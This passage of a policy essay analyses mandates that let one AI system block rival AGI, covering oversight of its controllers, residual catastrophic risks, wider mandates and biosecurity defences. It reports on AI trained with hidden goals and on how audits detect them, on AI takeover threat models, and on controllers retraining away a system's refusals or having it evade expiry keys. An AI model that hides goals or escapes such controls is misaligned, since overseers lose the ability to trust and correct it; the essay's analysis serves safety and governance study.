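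A dishonest member would probably go around the council. The technicians who run the system could copy its weights and start a second one that obeys only them. Scher and colleagues mention that the United States and China could discourage withdrawal from the treaty by installing switches that let each permanently shut down the other's chip clusters. Similar switches would also work against a government that seized the permitted system, if it had no copy elsewhere. Using them would suspend the system's enforcement of the ban, so members might hesitate until it was too late.

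Publishing the system's instructions would let outsiders see whom it is supposed to obey. Davidson and colleagues also want AI developers to adopt rules against helping with coups, and to audit their systems for secret loyalties. A dishonest controller could publish one set of instructions and train the system on another, but auditors might detect this. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed.

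Auditors would need deep access to the system, which the controllers could refuse by arguing that it would help people hide AI projects. An audit also covers only the version the auditors saw. The day after an audit, a controller who can retrain the system could remove its refusal to help with a coup, so retraining should need as many signatures as a new order.

Rules for amendment and expiry are easy to evade if the controllers can choose who votes. In March 1933 the German parliament passed an act that let Hitler's government make laws by itself. The act received the two-thirds majority that the constitution required, but the authorities had arrested Communist deputies or driven them into hiding. It was due to expire after four years, but by 1937 the parliament contained no opposition and renewed it.

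Drafters could make lock-in harder by requiring approval from bodies in several countries, in two votes some years apart. They would also need to limit emergency powers. In the treaty draft, the head of the technical body can immediately change some limits if delay would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. A controller with a similar power over the permitted system could reissue the same order every month unless the rules forbade it.

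An expiry date protects people better if the system stops without anyone having to vote against its controllers. For example, it might need new digital keys each year from institutions in several countries. Controllers could try to steal the keys or order the system to find a way to run without them, so this safeguard would work best on a system too weak to break it. But such a system might also be too weak to block every rival.

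The controllers' authority should also have its own expiry date, separate from the ban on rivals. If both expired together, governments could avoid another race to superintelligence only by renewing the controllers' powers, and few would dare to vote against that. If only the controllers' authority expired, the system could pass to new controllers or shut down, and human inspectors could try to keep enforcing the ban.

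## How large the remaining risk is and how it grows with time

The table compares the main dangers that a blocking mandate leaves open over a century, assuming the mandate works perfectly. The last column compares the mandate with an unrestrained race to superintelligence.

| Harm | Likelihood in a century | Deaths | Could people recover? | Effect of the mandate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered epidemic | About 1 in 4 for 100,000 deaths, far lower for billions | Thousands to billions | Usually | Lowers the risk somewhat |
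| Cyberattack | Near certain, but rarely catastrophic | Usually few | Usually, within months | Lowers the risk if defenders catch up |
| Authoritarian rule with legal AI | Already happening | Up to millions | Often, after decades | Mixed |
| Mirror life or nanotechnology weapons | Unknown | Possibly everyone | Perhaps not | Delays the danger |
| Full-scale nuclear war | About 1 in 20 | Up to billions | Probably, over generations | A treaty lowers the risk; a bid for monopoly raises it |
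| Lock-in by controllers | Unknown | Possibly few | No | A treaty lowers the risk; a monopoly may raise it |

Most of these entries are rough judgements. The epidemic figure extends the 2025 expert baseline of 0.3% a year over a century, and the nuclear war figure is a guess by the philosopher Toby Ord. The most common harms are mostly recoverable. Lock-in is the hardest to undo, though it would rank near the bottom by deaths because it might kill hardly anyone.

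### Ord's estimates without AI

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from each of several causes within the next hundred years. Aird (2020) lists Ord's figures in a database of similar published estimates.

| Cause | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen dangers from human activity | 1 in 30 |
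| Other dangers from human activity | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Volcanoes, asteroids and other natural causes | 1 in 10,000 |

If a mandate removes the AI risk completely and the other risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all the others is (29/30)² × (49/50) × (999/1,000)³ × (9,999/10,000)², or about 0.913. That leaves an 8.7% chance of catastrophe. With AI included, the same method gives 17.8%, so on these figures a perfect mandate cuts the risk by about half. Ord's own total is slightly lower than 17.8%, at 1 in 6.

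This calculation is only an illustration, because it rests on one person's judgements from 2020, and Ord says each could easily be three times too high or too low. The total would be about 3% if all the remaining estimates were three times too high, and about 25% if they were all three times too low. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, Aird suspects that even a factor of three understates the uncertainty.

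Almost all of the 8.7% comes from three causes, two of which are catch-all categories. "Other dangers" covers dystopias, nanotechnology, aliens, microbes brought back from other planets, and radical scientific experiments. "Unforeseen dangers" has no list of specific risks. Ord may be right to reserve a large share for things nobody has thought of, but no one can check its size.

It is also unclear what Ord counts as unaligned AI. He mostly discusses a system that seizes control, but he also mentions deliberate misuse and a slow handover of power to machines. Aird could not tell whether the 1 in 10 includes these last two. If it does, removing the whole estimate also removes dangers that a blocking mandate leaves open, and 8.7% is too low. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, published by Forethought, lists AI takeover, takeover by the people who control superintelligence, and new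 destructive technologies as separate dangers.

Other errors could make 8.7% too high. Ord thought there was about an even chance that people would build something more intelligent than humanity this century. Such a machine would probably speed up work on pathogens and nanotechnology, so his estimates for those dangers may already include some of the risk it would add. If so, a mandate that blocked the machine would reduce those dangers as well.

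The risks also affect one another. Ord rates the direct risk from nuclear war at 1 in 1,000, but guesses that about a tenth of all existential risk would disappear if the great powers were certain to stay at peace. That is about 1.7 percentage points, 17 times his figure for nuclear war. Countries at war might, for example, develop engineered pathogens or abandon the agreements that keep other weapons in check. AI now links several risks as well, since the same legal models can help with biology, hacking and surveillance. Ord made his estimates before such models were in wide use.

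### Newer forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which AI experts estimated how likely it is that more than a tenth of the world's population will die within a five-year period. The experts considered one scenario in which progress is slow and AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant to human workers, and another in which progress is rapid and AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

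With rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 15% from any cause and 10% from AI. With slow progress, the median figure for AI was 2%, and the median expert attributed roughly 30% of the total risk to AI, which implies a total of about 7%. Subtracting the AI risk leaves about 5% from other causes in both scenarios, though combining medians in this way is crude.

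Moving from rapid to slow progress would therefore cut the total risk by about half, much as removing AI does with Ord's figures. The similarity is partly a coincidence, because the forecasts cover different events. The survey covers the death of a tenth of humanity, from which we could recover, while Ord gives a slightly higher probability to something far worse. The survey also leaves out a permanent dictatorship that kills few people.

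The slow scenario matches a blocking mandate better than the rapid one does, but not very closely. It describes progress only up to 2030, so some experts may have expected AI to speed up later. The models of late 2026 can already do much more than assist. A freeze today would probably leave a risk from AI above the 2% in the slow scenario.

Smaller disasters are much more likely. The median expert estimated a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The forecasters most often expected this to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and AI that the mandate still allows could cause either.

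Forecasters disagree widely about the worst outcomes. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute describe a 2022 tournament in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent months debating these risks. At the end, the median superforecaster put human extinction by 2100 at 1%, and the median expert on the risks put it at 6%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later checked 38 short-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The two groups were about equally accurate, so their records give little reason to prefer either group's extinction forecast.

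*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that forecasts of extinction from AI are far too unreliable to be useful to governments. This is a good reason not to treat 8.7% as a measurement. But anyone who dismisses forecasts of other catastrophes as unreliable should be equally sceptical of the AI forecasts used to justify a mandate. Even without a reliable figure, we can work out how the risk depends on time.

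### Risks run once and risks run every year

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished step risks, which come from making a transition such as building the first superintelligence, from state risks, which last as long as people remain in a certain condition. Living with nuclear arsenals is a state risk because each year brings another chance of war. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan compares the two to climbing a mountain, where each stretch of the climb is dangerous and so is each day spent high up. Climbers who stop halfway avoid the next stretch, but they could still die in a storm while they wait.

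If the chance of catastrophe is h in every year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in T years is

1 − (1 − h)^T.

The term (1 − h) is the chance of getting through one year, and raising it to the power T gives the chance of getting through T years. At 0.2% a year, a figure that Aird's database attributes to a 2016 paper by Simpson, the cumulative risk is 2% over ten years, 18% over a hundred and 86% over a thousand. Ord's risk estimates, excluding AI, work out at about 0.09% a year.

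For more common disasters, forecasters can estimate h from the historical record. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) counted four major natural pandemics in the past hundred years: Covid-19, HIV/AIDS, and the influenza pandemics of 1957 and 1968. That is a rate of 4% a year, which gives a 33.5% chance of another within ten years. The group's six forecasters estimated 22%, which suggests they thought the historical rate overstated the danger. No such record exists for existential catastrophes, because the worst of them would leave no survivors.

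The yearly risk can also change during a halt. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause in AI development that ends the risk created by advancing to stronger systems. The risk from existing systems continues, but it falls as researchers learn how to make them safe. The model assumes that a year of safety research at the usual level cuts this risk to 36% of its earlier level, and it covers only the risk of losing control of AI. A blocking mandate does not fund the equivalent work on pathogens or coups, so the other yearly risks fall only if somebody else reduces them.

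If the total yearly risk starts at 0.2%, a steady change in it has a small effect over ten years and a very large one over a hundred.

| Yearly risk after the first year | Risk over 10 years | Risk over 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by 5% a year | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| Stays the same | 2.0% | 18% |
| Rises by 2% a year | 2.2% | 47% |

Cyber risk may well fall during a halt, as defenders patch a fixed supply of old software flaws. Biological risk seems more likely to rise, because design tools and laboratory automation would keep improving. Nobody knows which change would be larger.

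### A bridge or a permanent order

A mandate that only blocks rival AGI may be tolerable for a decade or two if people use the time to make superintelligence safer. Suppose that building it now carries a risk s₀ and building it after T years carries a lower risk s₁. Suppose also that a safe superintelligence would end the yearly risks. Waiting then improves the chance of survival as long as

(1 − h)^T × (1 − s₁) > 1 − s₀.

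At a yearly risk of 0.2%, it is worth waiting up to 27 years to cut the risk of the transition from 10% to 5%. Gan starts from a far more pessimistic worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which development at full speed has a 75% chance of catastrophe. In one of Gan's scenarios, safety research cuts this to 8%, which would justify waiting up to about 650 years at the same yearly risk. If nobody learns anything during the delay, the transition is no safer afterwards, and every year of waiting only adds risk.

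How long a mandate is worth keeping depends mostly on how dangerous superintelligence would be without it. MIRI's staff expect disaster, so they can consistently accept a very long halt. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly solved should want a short one, even if they agree with MIRI's staff about the risks of pandemics and war.

Under a permanent mandate, humanity never gets the benefit of a safe superintelligence. At Ord's rate for risks other than AI, the chance of an existential catastrophe would reach about 60% over a thousand years. Thorstad's *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) extends a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski to examine how high risks affect the value of preventing them. In a simple version with the same risk r every century, humanity can expect to survive (1 − r)/r more centuries. That is 4.6 centuries if r is 17.8%, and 10.5 if the AI risk is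 removed.

Blocking AGI forever would therefore gain about six centuries on average. Those centuries would matter enormously to the people who lived in them, but they are short compared with the roughly 300,000 years our species has existed. To last much longer, humanity would have to reduce the other risks too. Some philosophers expect this, and call the present a "time of perils" that will give way to a much safer era. Thorstad argues that pessimism about existential risk tends to weaken the case for reducing it, because surviving one century is worth less if the next ones are just as dangerous. Under a permanent mandate with no other protection, each century would be roughly as dangerous as the last.

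### Superintelligence before nanotechnology

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) reasoned that if superintelligence is possible, somebody will probably build it eventually, so humanity will have to face its risks at some point. If it goes well, superintelligence could help prevent other catastrophes, including war or terrorism with advanced nanotechnology. If nanotechnology comes first, people must survive it without a superintelligence's help and then still face the risk from superintelligence. Bostrom concluded that building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible" seemed to be the way to minimise the overall risk.

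In a survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, the median participant gave superintelligent AI a 5% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and gave nanotechnology weapons the same. As an illustration, we can treat each figure as the risk of facing that technology without help. If nanotechnology comes first, the combined risk is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. If superintelligence comes first and then removes the danger from nanotechnology, the risk is 5%.

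This advantage is lost if the permitted system only blocks rivals. Its makers have already taken the 5% risk of building a superintelligence, but the 5% risk from nanotechnology remains. The system might be able to design a defence against nanotechnology weapons in an afternoon, but its mandate doesn't include doing so. The total risk is therefore 9.75%, whichever technology comes first.

The usual defence of a narrow mandate is that a system with one job is easier to align. Whether this outweighs the risks the mandate leaves open depends on how risky a broader system would be. If a broad system had a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe, a narrow one would be safer as long as its own risk was below about 47%, even with the 5% risk from nanotechnology included. If the broad system's risk was only 5%, the narrow system would need to have no risk of its own to be equally safe.

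Under a treaty that allows no superintelligence, people also give up the help one could provide, but they avoid the risk of building it. Bostrom's argument assumes that somebody will eventually build a superintelligence, and a treaty that works perfectly prevents this for as long as it lasts. The argument applies again if governments mean to lift the ban one day, because people would have run the risks of the intervening years without a superintelligence and would still face the risk of building one.

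Bostrom's argument also depends on a superintelligence that people can trust with the job. He expected it to quickly develop weaponry "probably capable of safely disarming a nuclear power". This could end the risk of nuclear war, but it could also let whoever controls the superintelligence disarm every country except their own. Part of the protection Bostrom hoped for would therefore increase the risk of lock-in.

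Bostrom later became less keen on speed. By the time of *Superintelligence*, he judged the state risks of life before AI to be low compared with the step risk of building it, so he thought fast progress in computer hardware was probably undesirable. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on the book, raises an objection based on the "Great Filter", the idea that something stops nearly all planets from producing a civilisation that spreads through space. A rogue superintelligence is a poor candidate for the filter, since it might spread through space itself and astronomers would then see signs of it. If the filter still lies ahead, it is therefore more likely to be something else, which would mean that waiting is more dangerous than Bostrom thought. But the filter may lie behind us, for example because life almost never begins. In that case, the absence of visible civilisations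 is little evidence about the dangers of this century.

### Whether humanity would survive the other dangers

Scher and colleagues list several harms that could come from AI used as a tool, including wars, cyberattacks, new biological weapons and extreme concentrations of power. They accept that these could be unprecedented catastrophes, but write that "humanity can probably survive them". They consider an AI that permanently disempowers people a greater and less reversible danger, so they build their treaty around superintelligence.

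This seems right for most of the harms on their list. Ord thinks even a full-scale nuclear war would have only about a 2% chance of ending humanity's potential. Cyberattacks are less destructive than that, and the epidemics in most forecasts would kill a tiny fraction of the world's people.

However, even if humanity would probably survive any one great catastrophe, its chance of surviving all of them falls as their number grows. With a 95% chance of surviving each of ten, it would have only a 60% chance of surviving them all. A catastrophe that humanity survived could also end the mandate. After a nuclear war, the surviving governments might be unable to inspect one another's data centres, and some might think an AGI was their best hope of recovery.

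Experts disagree most about engineered pandemics. Ord's estimate is 1 in 30 for the century. Aird's database lists a 2017 paper by Millett and Snyder-Beattie that puts the yearly risk of existential catastrophe from biological war or terrorism at 0.00019%, or about 1 in 5,000 over a century. James Fodor, replying to Ord, estimates the risk of extinction from engineered pandemics at 1 in 500,000, though he says nobody should take his figure very seriously. All three estimates predate today's AI. The low estimates are somewhat plausible because, to cause extinction, a disease would have to reach every isolated community and kill nearly everyone it infected. Mirror bacteria are the most worrying exception, since they might also destroy crops and wild ecosystems.

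Using Fodor's estimate instead of Ord's lowers the remaining risk from 8.7% to 5.6%. Almost all of the 5.6% comes from unforeseen dangers and from the category that includes nanotechnology and dystopia, so someone who thinks no disease could end civilisation could still consider the remaining risk large.

Lock-in can be an existential catastrophe without killing anyone, so survival is also the wrong test for it. The claim by Scher and colleagues is fairly convincing for their own treaty, which has no permitted system and would last perhaps decades, but it is much weaker for a monopoly.

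Probable survival is a low standard, even for a treaty. Scher and colleagues call a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, and point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly. At Ord's rate, a 30-year halt would carry a 2.7% risk of existential catastrophe from causes other than unaligned AI, also far more than the nuclear industry would accept.

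## Whether to widen the mandate or cover the rest by other means

One way to address the risks that a blocking mandate leaves open is to add duties to it. Another is to keep it narrow and rely on other institutions, such as health agencies, courts and software companies. A wider mandate needs more surveillance and more agreement among states. The other institutions already exist, but they are slow and their rules have gaps.

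### Proposals for a wider mandate

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel described an early version in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011). His AI Nanny would be about as far above people in intelligence as people are above apes, which he considers only mildly superhuman. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a very large number of robots. Its goals would include preventing any technology that threatened its work, and helping to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity. *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (Goertzel, 2012) presents the Nanny as protection against AI, nanotechnology and synthetic biology. The Nanny would have to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

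In July 2025 Eric Neyman proposed a "night watchman", a superintelligence that keeps the peace between countries (Neyman, 2025, *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*). The name comes from a form of government, popularised by the philosopher Robert Nozick, that does little more than protect people from violence and theft. Neyman's system would block rival superintelligences, invasions, genocide and large-scale bioterrorism, but leave ordinary murders to national police. It would also stop countries from claiming large parts of space too early, entrenching dictatorships with AI, or using extortion in negotiations. It would keep improving itself so that it could safely let other people's AI become more capable too. Neyman assumes that developers have already learned to align such a system.

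Bostrom's remedy for a vulnerable world does not need a superintelligence. States would need "preventive policing" good enough to stop almost any individual or small group that begins preparing an act of mass destruction. The world would also need institutions that can make states cooperate when their vital security is at stake. Bostrom argues the two together would protect civilisation from most dangerous inventions, but he doesn't claim this benefit outweighs the drawbacks.

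| Duty | AI Nanny | Night watchman | Bostrom's remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block rival superintelligence | Yes, for up to 200 years | Yes, unless it has audited the rival | Where it endangers civilisation |
| Stop mass-casualty terrorism | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stop wars | Implied by its control of the world | Invasions, with possible exceptions | Wars between great powers |
| Restrict other dangerous technologies | Yes | Only to prevent a catastrophe | Yes |
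| Prevent lock-in and early claims to space | Not listed | Yes | No |
| End disease and scarcity | Yes | No | No |

### What each added duty demands

The added duties differ greatly in how much the enforcer must watch, how often people will dispute its decisions, and how much states must agree on beforehand. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Duty | What the enforcer must watch | Disputed cases | Agreement among states |
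|---|---|---|---|
| Block rival AGI | Chips, data centres and specialist researchers | Some, about which research counts | Hard, though states fear one another's AI |
| Stop invasions | Armies and borders | Few, but very serious | Very hard |
| Stop bioterrorism | Small laboratories, suppliers, perhaps individuals | Some, because defensive research looks similar | Easy on the aim, hard on inspections |
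| Delay claims to space | Launches | Many, about when to allow them | Hard for the leading space powers |
| Prevent lock-in by rulers | Domestic politics | Very many | Nearly impossible with dictatorships |
| Stop illegitimate persuasion | Speech and private messages | Very many | Very hard |

Inspectors can find a large data centre by tracing its chips and power lines. A laboratory that could grow a dangerous germ is harder to find, because it might fit in a few rented rooms and is hard to tell from a harmless one. To identify it, inspectors have to learn what people are doing inside, and often why.

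Bostrom illustrates how far this could go with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom calculates that this would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. It could also imprison many innocent people. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people worldwide, would commit mass murder whatever the penalty. He expects that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would accept locking up 100 innocent people for every real plotter. At that ratio, catching 8,000 plotters would put 800,000 innocent people in prison.

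Neyman hopes for "minimally intrusive surveillance" and guesses that finding bioterrorists would not be very hard for a superintelligence. One commenter on his proposal suggests limiting the intrusion by using AI inspectors, which could search a house for weapons, report only on weapons, and then have their memory erased, whereas a human inspector can't forget what else he saw. Another replies that nobody would have reason to trust a promise to do this, and that once governments had such searches they would want to use them for other crimes. Bostrom suggests that a surveillance system should run only with the permission of several independent parties, and should release only the facts that each official needs. These ideas make a duty to prevent bioterrorism more acceptable, but nobody has shown that they work on a large scale.

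Good policing at home would not be enough to protect against a weapon that could kill billions, because an attack could come from a single state that refused to monitor its citizens. Bostrom accepts that such a state might refuse for admirable reasons, such as a constitutional right to privacy, and that other states would still have grounds to complain. A duty to prevent bioterrorism may therefore require foreigners to override a free country's constitution.

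Invasions are much easier to see, since satellites can photograph an army gathering at a border. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, Neyman's night watchman would warn Russia that the attack would fail and, if Russia went ahead, would destroy its weapons without injuring anyone. Taiwan is a harder case because China regards the island as its own territory, and Neyman concedes that the major powers might have to make an exception for it to get China's consent. A commenter asks what the system would do if China sent police officers to make arrests in Taiwan, or if an ethnic group tried to secede from a government that was massacring it. In these cases the enforcer could usually find out what had happened without much trouble, but it would also have to decide who was in the right.

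Even the facts are unclear in cases of persuasion. Another commenter fears that one superpower could use a superintelligence to disrupt the other's culture. To prevent this, the watchman would have to tell propaganda from honest argument in a country's films, news and private conversations. Neyman's rule against extortion in negotiations has a similar difficulty, because most bargaining involves some form of pressure. For example, many people would want to allow a threat to impose sanctions unless a government frees its political prisoners.

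Neyman would settle unclear cases through a kind of court, or have the system work out a fair bargain between the world powers, in proportion to their power. The second method would favour strong states in disputes where weak ones most need protection. If claims to space are delayed and the system forbids war, countries that can't agree on how to divide space will need a fallback rule, and whoever writes that rule will influence every later negotiation. The mandate's drafters might then have to settle questions that Neyman hopes to leave to a wiser generation.

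### The case for staying narrow

Each added duty gives developers more to align and more that can fail, as Rob Bensinger of MIRI argues in defence of minimal systems. It may also lose the support of a state that would have accepted the other duties. One of Neyman's commenters calls his extra duties poison pills, because a leader who fears rogue superintelligence might accept a ban on it but refuse to give up the option of invading as a last resort.

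In a monopoly, though, a wider mandate might be easier to agree on. If the United States controlled a system that only blocked rival AGI, China would have to trust the United States never to use it in a war. A night watchman that stopped every invasion, including American ones, would offer China some protection in return for giving up its own superintelligence. Neyman expects that some version could satisfy all the major powers, provided they could check how the developers trained it. If they could not trust a single system, he suggests using two, with China's overseeing America and its allies and America's overseeing everyone else. He admits that the two systems might disagree about Taiwan.

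A narrow mandate also gives officials less power to abuse. Inspectors who look only for chips have no reason to keep files on what people read or whom they meet. This protection is real under a treaty, where the inspectors have limited equipment as well as limited orders, but much weaker in a monopoly, where the controllers can give the system new orders.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts the case for strong governance more generally. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Hanson, 2018), a reply to an early version of Bostrom's paper, he objects that Bostrom looks for new benefits of governance without looking for new harms. Hanson had seen no data showing that small groups are becoming more destructive, and he quotes Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's, who had found no strong trend either. He warns that rules designed for extreme cases tend to be bad rules, and says governments responded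 badly to extreme scenarios about nanotechnology.

Hanson's demand for data is reasonable for gradual changes, such as better guns, but less useful for sudden inventions, since no one could have predicted Hiroshima from a graph of bomb damage up to 1944. His warning about extreme cases is harder to answer, and it applies to a ban on AGI as well as to a panopticon. But if a narrow ban proves unnecessary, the world loses the benefits of one technology, while an unnecessary panopticon takes away everyone's privacy.

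The other main argument for a narrow mandate is that it gives ordinary institutions time to deal with everything else, but they may use that time badly. The superpowers feared nuclear war for decades but achieved only limited disarmament. They could have greatly reduced the danger by dismantling most of their weapons, which Bostrom says would also have saved more than $10 trillion. Biology gives a similar example. Scientists made poliovirus from chemicals in 2002, and private groups wrote software to screen DNA orders within a few years, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). The United States did not make screening compulsory for federally funded scientists until November 2026.

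The mandate's duties may also grow, even if its drafters don't intend them to. In September 2001 Congress authorised the president to use force against those responsible for the attacks on New York and Washington and anyone who had sheltered them. Thirteen years later the government relied on the same text to fight Islamic State, which had by then broken with al-Qaeda. The people who control a permitted system could stretch the meaning of "rival AGI project" in the same way, or openly add a duty, for instance after an epidemic.

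Bostrom argues that a surveillance system built carefully in calm times might reduce the risk of tyranny if it keeps governments from building a worse one in a panic. He also thinks a system built only after a dangerous discovery could come too late, because there might be only days to respond. However, the next government could also use a system left on standby, and it may be less scrupulous. It is safer to agree in advance who may add a duty to the mandate and how that duty would expire. Treaty drafters could also give any new duty to a separate body, so that officials who inspect laboratories never acquire the powers of those who inspect chips.

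### One team or many institutions

An enforcer with more duties has more occasions to use force, so it matters more who the enforcer is. Andrew Critch objects to plans in which a single AI company uses its AGI to shut down every other project by sabotage or threats. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (Critch, 2022), he predicts that such a company would attract people who distrust outsiders, and that they would come to distrust one another as the staff grew. If they built something powerful, they would feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors could defend themselves. Much of this harm would begin when the company adopted the plan, even if it never built an AGI.

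Critch agrees that humanity should develop ways to destroy hardware in an emergency, for example if an AGI spread across the internet. He only opposes leaving this to the companies that build AGI. A company would probably develop other surprising abilities first, and it could demonstrate them to influential outsiders who had not believed they were possible. Those outsiders could then help regulate AI, so the company would not have to stop everyone else alone. Critch prefers a "pivotal process" of this kind, in which many states and companies share the work.

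Bensinger replied under *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* that Critch's argument conflates two meanings of "safer". Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, American regulators kept some tests off the market, which reduced the harm from bad tests, but the shortage of tests did much more harm. In the same way, a rule against drastic acts might make one careful company harmless while leaving the world in greater danger from careless ones. Bensinger expects careful projects to be slower anyway, so he worries that extra steps and committees would use up whatever time they had. He estimated only a 2–5% chance that, if the future is saved, a distributed process is what saves it.

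A commenter on Critch's first post objected more bluntly that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. That criticism was fair in 2022, when few governments took the danger seriously. MIRI later moved from pivotal acts to a treaty, partly because it found politicians more willing to listen than it had expected. This gives Critch some support, but it does not settle whether a treaty can work in time, which was Bensinger's main concern.

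Another commenter questions whether other AGI projects would eventually cause extinction if the world let them continue, as both Critch and his opponents assume. The leading project could use its safe AGI to produce vaccines, deter attackers and help rivals reach compromises. If these defences worked well enough, neither a company nor a treaty would need to stop the other projects.

### How far ordinary defences can go

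Scher and colleagues think defence will not be enough. Some weapons, possibly including biological ones, may be cheap to use and almost impossible to defend against. Defenders may eventually secure all critical software, but attackers will probably have capable AI first. A superintelligence might also invent advanced nanotechnology or new methods of psychological manipulation. Scher and colleagues consider it overwhelmingly likely that at least one technology will be catastrophic and too difficult to defend against.

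They use this argument to show that defence cannot replace a ban on superintelligence, but it also suggests that defence may not be enough even with a ban. A working ban would prevent the inventions that only a superintelligence could make and would probably help software defenders catch up, but it would not make germs easier to defend against. In *Narrow AI Nanny*, Turchin says one reason to have AI police the world is that a delay to AGI would leave people exposed to biological attack.

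The most developed defence against biological attack is DNA screening. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that requires anyone with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that suppliers must check their customers, screen all but the shortest orders, and keep records for at least eight years. New machines that print DNA inside a laboratory must run only jobs authorised by approved screening software. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

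The policy's largest gap is that privately funded buyers can still use suppliers that don't screen. The biologist Kevin Esvelt, quoted in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), welcomes the policy but also sees loopholes in the rule on short sequences. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins, points out in the same article that it applies only in America and doesn't cover machines already in use or other ways of altering DNA. She would spend more on vaccines and on preparing hospitals, which also help against natural epidemics.

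Congress could close the largest gap. Bills in both chambers would extend screening, and GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) shows that many scientists and companies support a legal requirement. Other countries might follow without a treaty, because foreign suppliers that want American customers would have to meet American rules (Hopkins, 2026, *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*). Screening software is also improving. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) found that recently updated programs could detect AI-altered proteins, but it calls for new methods to keep up with AI. The biosecurity group Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen by 2030 (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). Because the rest might not, it also wants to make it hard for attackers to find out which suppliers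 would let an order through.

AI tools that design biological sequences face fewer limits. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes that the new policy puts duties on DNA suppliers and their customers, but not necessarily on developers of design tools. According to NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility*, Google DeepMind has built a prototype that adds a hidden mark to AI-generated proteins without impairing their function. Suppliers could check for the mark and examine those orders more closely. But an attacker could use a tool that adds no mark, so this would work best if developers also restricted access to the most dangerous tools.

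Software mainly lacks people to make and install repairs. Governments could pay the volunteers who maintain widely used code and require manufacturers to support their products for longer. From December 2027, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of most connected products to provide security updates, usually for at least five years. That will help with new routers and cameras, but not with old factory equipment.

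Domestic checks on power are the hardest to supply from outside. The EU's AI Act already bars police from using live facial recognition in public places except for certain purposes, such as finding a kidnapped child. Legislatures elsewhere could pass similar laws and require a human officer to approve any use of force. These rules work where judges can enforce them against the government. They would accomplish little in a dictatorship, and an AI treaty that needs the dictator's cooperation can hardly impose them.

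### The same plot under three arrangements

Suppose a trained biologist with private money rents a small laboratory and tries to start an epidemic, with advice from an open-weight model released before the mandate began. Suppose the plot has a 10% chance of success if only the ordinary police are there to stop it. This figure and those that follow are invented only to show how the arrangements differ.

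Under a mandate that only blocks rival AGI, AI inspectors have no reason to visit the biologist, who owns one ordinary computer and trains no models. The chance of success therefore stays at 10%.

A night watchman has orders to find such plots. If it stops 95% of them, the chance that one succeeds falls to 0.5%. To do this, it has to monitor small laboratories everywhere. If it monitors 100,000 of them and wrongly flags one in 1,000 each year, it disrupts 100 innocent laboratories a year.

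The third arrangement combines a blocking mandate with ordinary biosecurity. Suppose that filters on AI models, DNA screening, and a fast public health response would each stop half of the plots that reach them. Together they would cut the chance of success from 10% to 1.25% (10% × 0.5³). But this biologist uses an open model with no filters and pays a supplier that doesn't screen, so only the public health response can stop the plot, and the chance of success is 5%.

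| Arrangement | One plot succeeds | At least one of ten succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Pure blocking mandate | 10% | 65% |
| Blocking plus biosecurity, with gaps | 5% | 40% |
| Blocking plus biosecurity, gaps closed | 1.25% | 12% |
| Night watchman | 0.5% | 5% |

On these figures, closing the gaps achieves most of what the night watchman would, without a superintelligence or a search of every laboratory. Compulsory screening is cheap by comparison, and a country can adopt it even if the world never agrees to a blocking mandate. If the worst result is an epidemic that civilisation would recover from, the difference between 12% and 5% is probably too small to justify the added risk of tyranny.

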